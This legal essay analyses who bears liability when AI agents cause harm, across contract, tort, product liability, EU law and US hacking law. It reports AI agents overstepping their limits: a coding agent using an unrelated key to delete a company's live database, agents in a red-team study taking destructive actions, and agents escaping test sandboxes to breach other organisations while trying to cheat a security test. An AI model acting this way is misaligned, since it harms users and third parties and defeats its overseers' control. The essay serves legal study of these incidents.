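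Mik takes the opposite view in a 2020 article on automation and contract law. She argues that computers remain tools however unpredictable they become, so contract law can attribute their output to the people who use them without inventing a new kind of agent. UNCITRAL's guide also states that automated systems have no independent will, and its drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise.

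A label alone does not decide who should bear a loss, but the sceptics also have a practical argument. A merchant can sue a human agent who acts without authority. If an AI agent exceeds its authority and the user is not liable, the merchant has nobody to sue unless the operator is liable. The user could also set a low limit that nobody else can see, wait to learn whether the wine rises in value, and then ratify or disown the purchase, which would be unfair to the merchant. The threat of having to pay gives human agents a reason to stay within their limits, but it cannot deter software.

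A merchant could protect itself if it could check an AI agent's authority before accepting an order. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can confirm that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it has or who is responsible for it. Until merchants can check, applying agency law in full would leave them exposed to limits on an agent's authority that they could not discover.

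Article 8 keeps much of what is useful in the analogy and avoids most of that danger. It lets the user out of a contract only when the other side had reason to suspect that something was wrong. A café owner would not have to pay for ten thousand cases of wine, because the seller would have had reason to suspect a mistake. The restaurant owner would still have to pay for her $20,000 order, though she could have refused it if her friend had placed it.

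## Who answers in tort when an AI system causes harm

Under contract law, the restaurant owner may have to pay for wine she never wanted, because she and the merchant dealt with each other, even if only through software. Someone harmed by an AI system without any such dealings has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

Suppose a landlord rents an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to cut the gas bill. On a freezing night the agent switches the boiler off, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the ovens in the ground-floor bakery. The landlord is the user, a software firm is the operator, and another company developed the model, but none of them told the agent to switch the boiler off.

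The baker can point to earlier carelessness, such as letting the agent control the boiler without setting a minimum temperature, or to a defect in the software. As with the Law Commission's household robot, a court would not need to decide whose act this was.

### Who owed the baker a duty, and what care required

In California, the baker could easily establish a duty of care, the first element of negligence. State law already makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when reviewing an AI bill in 2025.

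English courts look harder at whether a defendant owed a duty of care when the defendant is further from the injury. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered this in its legal statement of 7 July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers only unintended harm. One of its examples is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the tool's maker may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that a radiologist would struggle to spot. The taskforce thought the developer of the underlying general model was unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough.

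Under that approach, the baker has a good claim against the landlord and the operator, since anyone who sells heating software should know that pipes freeze. Her claim against the developer is weaker, because the model is also used for unrelated tasks such as writing speeches, and the developer may never have heard of the heating product.

A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is easier to hold liable, because it knows more about how people use the chatbot. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending California case, a family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide and that OpenAI should have built in protections for vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times, as Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

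The next element is breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. A court would ask how each defendant chose and tested the system, how closely anyone supervised it, and whether it was sensible to use AI for the job. Because programmers do not write learned behaviour themselves, the taskforce expects judges to focus on the training data and the tests. Mandagere adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the system's failure hard to predict.

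### Proving that the carelessness mattered

The baker must also show that the flood would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. How hard this is depends on which precaution the defendant failed to take.

A minimum temperature enforced by ordinary software would have kept the boiler on every time, so its absence clearly caused the flood. Extra safety training for the model is different, because it only changes the odds. Suppose tests show that the agent switches the boiler off on 10 of every 100 freezing nights, and that the training its developer skipped would have reduced this to 6. The developer's carelessness made a flood two-thirds more likely. But six of every ten floods would have happened anyway, so the baker cannot prove that the training would probably have prevented hers, and she loses. The usual test therefore makes it easier to sue over missing limits around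 a model than over the model itself.

English law has some exceptions. In *Fairchild* (2002), which concerned workers who had inhaled asbestos, the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk of disease, because it was scientifically impossible to show whose asbestos had caused it. The taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach to AI because of its opacity. However, A&O Shearman point out that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it probably would not help with ruined ovens. Another exception covers several careless parties who each contributed to a single harm, even if no one contribution was necessary for it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce as seeing "no reason in principle" why this could not apply to AI.

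Missing records can also help a claimant. If the operator should have logged the agent's steps but did not, an English judge may read the claimant's evidence generously and the operator's critically. Experts could also rerun the system with different settings to estimate what it would have done.

### Whether the agent's own choice breaks the chain

In negligence, as in Clarida's test for copyright, another person's independent act can break the causal link to the defendant. The taskforce's example is a knife manufacturer, who knows some buyers will commit crimes but is not generally liable when one stabs somebody.

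The operator of the heating agent could likewise try to argue that the agent's own choice came between the operator's work and the flood, because the agent weighed the options and decided to switch off the boiler, which nobody had suggested. The more independently an agent acts, the more its choices resemble the knife buyer's.

But the law excuses the knife manufacturer because there is a criminal to blame, whom the victim can sue. If the AI agent's choice broke the chain of causation, the baker might have nobody to sue. The taskforce preferred to compare AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches, the child's decision to light one does not usually excuse the adult.

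The taskforce found that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes from this that a developer's risk of liability grows with the autonomy of its system.

Much depends on what counts as the same "kind" of act. Blycha and colleagues argue that tort law requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. On their view, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make further incidents foreseeable, and an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that could support their argument. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts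 and broad control of test computers. Some agents took destructive actions. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were trying to provoke failures and chose generous permissions, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often they would happen in a well-run business.

Blycha and colleagues' argument can go too far. If the relevant kind of act is "doing something unauthorised", every act of an AI agent is foreseeable and the taskforce's exception has no use. It seems fairer to describe the kind of act more narrowly. The operator of an agent told to save gas should expect that it may well turn the heating down too far, but has less reason to expect it to post the tenants' bank details online.

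### California's AB 316

California has dealt with part of this argument by statute. AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail", according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

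AB 316 lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, as the legislature clarified in amendments on 2 September 2025. It therefore does not make anybody strictly liable. The baker would still have to prove either duty, breach, causation and loss, or a defective product.

In her case the operator could not defend itself before a Californian jury by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to switch off a boiler in January, that the flood would have happened anyway, or that the landlord had ignored its instructions. Baker McKenzie think the statute squarely rejects the idea that autonomy breaks the chain of accountability, which is true when autonomy is the whole defence. But "the agent did something nobody could have foreseen" is very close to "the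 agent did it by itself", and judges will have to decide when a defendant has merely reworded the forbidden defence.

AB 316 probably matters most early in a case, because it removes an argument that might otherwise have ended some claims before anyone examined how the company tested the system or what permissions it granted.

### Passing the loss along the supply chain

Companies in a supply chain usually have contracts with one another, and the UK taskforce expects these to decide most disputes between them. A&O Shearman calls application developers, the firms that build products on other companies' models, the "squeezed middle". Their customers may demand compensation when the product fails, while the model's developer has excluded or capped its own liability. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits under American law also distance the organisations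 that create AI products from the harm those products cause.

A defendant keeps some duties however carefully it chooses its suppliers. In the taskforce's example, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool from another firm, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, because safe treatment is its own responsibility. The patient therefore does not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. The trust can then claim a contribution from the tool's maker.

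A developer usually has a good defence if an outsider misused its system. The taskforce would make exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and for a company that could and should have prevented the misuse. It expects cases against makers of general-purpose systems to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts that a general-purpose system is much like a knife, because one person could do much more damage with it.

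Overall, the taskforce concludes that England needs no special liability regime for AI. Its chair, Vos, one of England's most senior judges, defended its work to an Australian audience in August in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). He said that a company may well be liable if it markets chatbot friends to teenagers without controls on how they respond to questions about self-harm.

The statement is less definite about AI agents. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledged that agents working together or with little supervision can behave unpredictably, and that courts may struggle to hold their providers liable unless tort law develops. This seems to conflict with the claim that liability for autonomous acts is "highly likely", but both can be true if the likely defendant is the business that deployed the agent rather than its provider. The baker may still need to sue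 a company further up the supply chain if her landlord has no money.

### Is AI software a product?

Product liability attracts claimants because it does not require proof of carelessness. Under American law, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or accompanying information, as *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains. This rule covers AI software only if the software counts as a product.

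American courts have traditionally distinguished between objects and ideas when deciding what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother blamed her son's killing on a formula that New Jersey judges used to assess defendants before trial. The Third Circuit held that the formula was not a product, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

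Trial judges have since begun to look at individual features. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over social media's effects on children, asked whether each alleged defect resembled a defect in a physical object, rather than deciding whether a whole platform was a product. She allowed claims over features such as weak parental controls.

The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on a chatbot app that imitates fictional characters. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals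 court ruled on the case.

Conway's distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design defects often appear as words. If a chatbot recommends a poisonous mushroom, a lawyer can call the recommendation a bad idea, as in *Winter*, or the result of poor testing. Companies may also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the claim, and Vos notes that American courts have ruled both ways on this. A claim against an AI agent's maker for switching off a boiler avoids most of the difficulty, because the baker is complaining about what the software did, not what it told her.

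Even then, strict liability may be less strict than it sounds. In many American states, the claimant must prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which raises many of the same questions as proving breach of a duty of care.

In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car, and covers property damage only when the property is private. The Law Commission is reviewing how the Act should treat software. Until the Act changes, a person harmed by pure software bears the loss herself if no defendant was careless and no contract applies. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

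### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, although a substantial update may make an old system count as new. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software if nobody supplies it commercially.

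A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The operator in the heating example would be the manufacturer, and the model's developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component. Manufacturers usually escape liability for defects that arise after a sale, but not when the defect comes from software updates, or a lack of safety updates, within their control.

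The directive also helps with proof. Once a claimant has shown enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

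If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The lower burden of proof could help a claimant who can show that an AI system probably failed but not why.

The baker herself would get nothing. She might meet the requirement that claimants be human beings, but the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as commercial ovens. If the water had ruined a tenant's piano, the tenant could claim. The directive also covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the destruction of data that the owner does not use professionally.

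A manufacturer can also use the system's unexpected choice as a defence. It is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law has removed this defence. The test is what anyone could have known rather than what the company knew, so it is harder to meet than the foreseeability test in negligence. An operator would have to argue that no available testing could have revealed that its agent might switch off a boiler.

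Chatbots raise another problem because many look more like services than products. Vos describes work by the European Law Institute that identifies three ways around this: the chatbot may itself be software on the market, a service that runs on defective software, or a component of an app that is clearly a product. He expects these distinctions to cause confusion.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, explained that the proposal responded to the difficulty victims face in gathering evidence. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A European baker must therefore rely on her own country's law of negligence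 or its equivalent, and she doesn't get the help with evidence that her tenant neighbour does.

### PocketOS and nine seconds in April

Many parties can have a share in one loss, as an incident at PocketOS shows. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

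The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting some storage. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed deletions. The storage held the live data and the backups PocketOS was relying on. The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

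Railway later recovered the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that the agent found a key and that the deletion ran immediately. Crane also wrote that customers could not limit what a key did, but Abdelwahab says narrower keys were available. He concedes that Railway had not made the right choice obvious.

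The table sets out arguments each party might face. No court has ruled on them.

| Party | Argument that it was careless | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | It left a powerful key where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere | It did not know the key could delete data, and its project rules restricted destructive commands |
| Cursor (operator) | Its product ran a destructive command without approval, although it advertised protection against this | The user decides what the agent can reach |
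| Anthropic (developer) | Its model did not follow the rules it was given | It supplied a general model and controlled neither the key nor the storage |
| Railway (cloud provider) | It deleted live data immediately, with no confirmation or way to undo it | The command came with a valid key, as thousands of legitimate commands do |

The claim against Railway looks strong on causation. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and the same delay on automated commands would have saved the data whatever the agent did. Railway added that delay within days, but American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence. PocketOS could instead rely on the earlier website delay, which shows that Railway knew about the precaution and was able to take it.

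The claim against Anthropic is the hardest, for the same reason the baker's claim over safety training failed. PocketOS would have to show that some reasonable change to the model would probably have prevented this deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model wrote it afterwards from the session record. That record, which includes the commands and the rules in force, would be more useful in court.

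A California jury could divide the fault. Suppose it put the loss at $100,000 and assigned 40% of the fault to PocketOS, 40% to Railway and 20% to Cursor. PocketOS could recover $60,000. But if its contracts capped each supplier's liability at a few months' fees, it might get only a small part of that.

AB 316 would bar Cursor and Anthropic from arguing that the agent caused the loss autonomously. Railway could arguably still make that argument, because it had not developed, modified or used this agent.

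The rental businesses are in the baker's position, but with less chance of success. They lost time and bookings rather than physical property, and courts in America and England are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the claimant has a special relationship with the defendant. Their natural claim is under their contracts with PocketOS. PocketOS could not defend itself against that claim by blaming its AI agent, and would have to try to recover the money from its suppliers. Europe's new directive would not help any of these businesses, since it excludes companies and data used for professional purposes.

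### When everyone was careful

Negligence works well for PocketOS because somebody could have limited the key or delayed the deletion. Critics object that careful companies will also cause harm, and that their victims will get nothing. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that a developer that carries out the standard safety tests is unlikely to be liable if somebody bypasses its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. The claimant has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer left out, which is impossible if nobody has yet invented one that works.

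Reasonable care applies to how a company deploys a model as well as to the model itself. A company may not know how to stop a model from making mistakes, but it can keep the model away from boiler controls or require a person to approve each deletion. If it can do neither, deploying the system at all may be careless. Negligence therefore still covers many accidents caused by AI agents. It is less useful for general-purpose systems, because strictly limiting what the model can do also removes much of its value.

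Strict liability goes further than negligence because the claimant does not have to identify a precaution the defendant failed to take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) recommended it for high-risk and general-purpose systems, arguing that judges know less about the technology than its makers and will struggle to decide how much care is enough. A company that must pay for every accident its system causes also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered.

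American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. A court might extend this liability to testing a model that can attack computer networks, but an agent that adjusts the heating is neither unusual nor especially dangerous.

However, strict liability raises the same problem as copyright, which is how to choose among the contributors, here the landlord, the operator and the developer. Europe's directive names the manufacturer, but a judge who extended the rule on dangerous activities to AI would first have to decide whether the developer or the company using the system was carrying on the activity.

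Strict liability helps victims only if the defendant can pay. A small firm that faces a potential loss far larger than its assets may take the risk and go bankrupt if the harm occurs. Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would let victims collect from an insurer. Insurers could also charge less to firms that keep separate backups or limit what their agents can do. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a registration system for AI agents, warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

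Insuring AI is harder than insuring cars because the accidents may not be independent. An insurer that covers a thousand landlords can pay for a burst pipe every week, but one faulty software update could switch off all their boilers on the same night. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Congress capped the industry's liability, and it now requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident.

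## Acts that require intent: unauthorised computer access and crime

The baker can win her claim without proving that anyone meant to flood her shop. A prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, because most serious crimes require one as well as a prohibited act. American criminal codes commonly recognise four guilty states of mind. A person acts purposely if she wants a result, knowingly if she is practically certain of it, recklessly if she sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason, and negligently if she should have noticed the risk but did not.

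An AI agent can break into a computer without anyone having any of these states of mind about the break-in. The agent might write in its record that a system is off limits but probably holds the answer. In an employee's email, that sentence would be the best evidence at his trial, but in an AI agent's record it proves no more about what any person knew than the shopping agent's note about the mispriced laptops did.

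Chatterjee and Fromer's theory that a machine can supply the volition required for copyright infringement is harder to extend to crime. The theory relies on copyright's aim of preserving authors' incentives, whereas a criminal conviction also expresses blame.

### When somebody wanted the break-in

Existing law readily covers a person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's network. Courts have long held that someone who commits a crime through an innocent helper, such as a young child or a deceived courier, commits it himself. A federal statute also punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it directly. The user has the required intent, so the agent's lack of a mind doesn't matter.

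According to Baker McKenzie, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with the help of AI, including anyone who uses AI agents to access data illegally to commit a crime or another unlawful act. An executive order can set prosecutors' priorities, but it cannot create a crime or remove something they have to prove. The order therefore does not change the law for cases where an AI agent gets into a computer and no person had an unlawful purpose.

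### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Comet browser

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from the 1980s. It is primarily a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it, and courts read its words the same way in both kinds of case. Someone who sues over unauthorised access to information must show that:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
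- the defendant had no authorisation, or went beyond it;
- the defendant obtained information by doing so;
- the computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce;
- the violation caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon used this law against Perplexity over its web browser, Comet, which came out in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's browser requests the next page from Amazon.

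Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of intruding "covertly" and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The accusation concerned the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity had chosen not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had switched on the AI agent, and Amazon needed that information to block the agent.

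Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal Act and a similar Californian one. Judge Maxine Chesney first indicated that it was a close call, but on 9 March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and vacated it on 4 August. No federal appeals court had previously considered how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

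### Who enters the computer

The appeal depended on how the court read the word "accessed". In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the statute's text, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. He read "whoever" to cover individuals and companies but not Perplexity's Assistant, which is "a tool, not a person". Either Perplexity or its user must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers.

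Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without Apple entering Amazon's store. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate websites on its own. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers directed its navigation. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. According to Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*, he added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

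Smith, joined by Tung, held that the user enters with the Assistant's help. The Supreme Court had explained in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith did not think this amounted to entry, though he left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained entry.

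Much therefore depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, those servers would request Amazon's pages, although the customer would type the same words and receive the same parcel. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court's majority refused to decide who was performing a television programme on the basis of a technical difference that customers could not see. Smith had a better reason to rely on such a difference, because the Act is about entering computers and the data's route is at least evidence of who entered.

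Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who asked it to shop there might be accomplices to a federal crime, and Smith doubted Congress had wanted that. His own reading makes customers the ones who enter, but this need not put them in more danger, because they have accounts and Amazon's permission to use the store. The Ninth Circuit has also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

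Perplexity wants a similar ruling from Judge Preska in the newspapers' copyright case, where it also describes its system as a tool that the user operates. Smith's opinion is of limited help to it. He confined the ruling to "access" under the hacking statutes and to the evidence before him, and expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The rule of lenity also does not obviously apply in a civil copyright case. If the test is whose computers contact the website, it may favour the newspapers on one point, because they allege that Perplexity's own crawlers collected their articles.

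### Whose permission counts

Perplexity also argued that it acted with its users' permission. The leading case on that argument is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered rewards to users who invited friends, then caused messages to go out to those friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, but Power carried on.

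The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Act by continuing after the letter. Users had willingly shared their login details, but as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, a site's operator can withdraw an outsider's access despite that consent. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw him out even though he has the key, because he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

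Judge Chesney took the same approach to Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found its access unauthorised whatever the user had agreed to, and noted Amazon's demands that Perplexity stop. The lawyer McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls her decision "a shockingly poor effort". That seems too harsh on the question of permission, where she was following binding precedent. Her short order was weaker on access, because she wrote little about why Perplexity, rather than the customer, was the one gaining access. *Power Ventures* helped little on this point because, as Smith pointed out, the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

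The August ruling therefore does not change the rule on permission. An AI company whose servers contact a website directly would still be at risk if it ignored a letter like Amazon's, even if every user had consented. It would first have to argue about access, as Perplexity did, and its argument would be weaker than Perplexity's.

### Whose intent counts

Perplexity argued that any intent the Assistant might seem to have is the user's, because software has no aims beyond the user's instructions. Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions are Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct them. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer, because Amazon's claim had already failed on access.

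Intent would probably not have been the obstacle in this case. A customer who tells the Assistant to buy batteries on Amazon intends to enter Amazon's store. Perplexity built a shopping agent and kept it running on Amazon's site after Amazon had objected, so it could hardly claim that it did not expect the visits. The Act also does not require intent to cause damage.

A vaguer instruction is a harder case. Suppose the customer asks for the cheapest batteries anywhere, and the agent gets into the members-only website of a wholesaler she has never heard of. On Smith's reasoning, she accessed the wholesaler's computer because her browser made the connection. But she did not do so intentionally, so if the company did not access anything, nobody has violated the Act. As in the archaeologist problem, the person who supposedly performed the act did not choose it.

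A court could avoid this by treating the company as the one that accesses a site the user never chose. Smith's comment about control on "a different record" does not rule that out. But showing that the company accessed the site would not prove that it intended to, and a company that sells a general shopping agent may have no particular site in mind.

### What counts as a loss

The loss requirement depends on the victim's costs, not on anyone's state of mind. Chesney accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, mostly on employees' time detecting Comet and building tools to block it. The Ninth Circuit did not review that finding.

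Perplexity still has an argument, because the Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. Paying engineers to keep out a shopping program is not obviously such a harm, although in *Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit had counted the staff time Facebook spent dealing with the intrusion. A company whose systems an AI agent has actually broken into would find it easier to prove loss, since the statute expressly covers the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data.

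### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the court refused and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The suit continues before Chesney because the appeal concerned only the temporary order.

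Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Depending on what Amazon can prove, the allegation could reopen the question of access, since Smith relied on the parties' account of which computers communicated with which.

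Constantin also describes a shift towards contract law. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details but cannot see them.

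Smith had mentioned this option, writing that his ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon need not prove intent in a contract claim, because a customer who breaks a promise is in breach whatever she was thinking. But the customer made the promise, so the claim is against her. Amazon can close her account, which few retailers want to do. To bring a claim against Perplexity or Meta, it needs either a contract with that company or another legal theory, such as that the company induced customers to break their contracts.

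### The break-ins of summer 2026

Comet's users wanted to visit Amazon, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents got into computers that apparently nobody had asked them to enter. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during testing, reached the open internet and breached other organisations.

One of the organisations was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Farrar writes that OpenAI's agents broke into it in July while trying to cheat on a security test, and that this surprised their developers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, attributes the incident to improper sandboxing. A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it.

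These cases are simpler than Amazon's in one respect. The company that runs such a test is developer, operator and user at once, so there is no customer to blame. It trained the model, designed the test, set the permissions and gave the instruction. The table compares the two situations. Its entries on the break-ins are inferences, since no court has considered those cases.

| Element | Comet on Amazon | An agent that leaves its test |
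|---|---|---|
| Access | The customer, according to the Ninth Circuit | Probably the company running the test |
| Authorisation | The customer consented and Amazon refused; not decided on appeal | None |
| Intent | The customer wanted to visit the store | Perhaps nobody's |
| Loss | Amazon's staff time; not decided on appeal | The victim's investigation and repairs |

Almost all the difficulty is in the third row. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents, partly because the Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm does not regard the agents' actions as independent of their creators. In Ohm's view, the law may treat a break-in by an agent as the company's act without the company having committed a crime.

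The Act's history supports him. It originally applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. A company that builds a leaky sandbox is careless, and Congress decided not to punish carelessness under this law.

If the test told the agents to attack practice computers, a prosecutor might instead rely on transferred intent. When a gunman aims at one person and hits another, criminal law transfers his intent to the person he hit. Perhaps the testers' intent to break into a practice computer could likewise transfer to Hugging Face. The argument probably fails, because the company running the test had the right to attack its own practice computer, so the testers had no guilty intent to transfer.

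### How a company can have a guilty mind

A company has no mind either, but for more than a century American courts have convicted companies of crimes that require intent. They do this by attributing employees' intent to the company. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose traffic managers had agreed to secret, illegal discounts for sugar refiners. Under the federal rule that developed, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of his work and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the employee is junior and his bosses had forbidden it.

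English law has traditionally been narrower, since prosecutors generally had to prove that a director, or someone else senior enough to be treated as the company itself, had the guilty mind. A 2023 statute extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. Both systems still require a human who had the necessary state of mind. An AI agent cannot take the employee's place, for the same reason that it cannot make its operator vicariously liable in tort.

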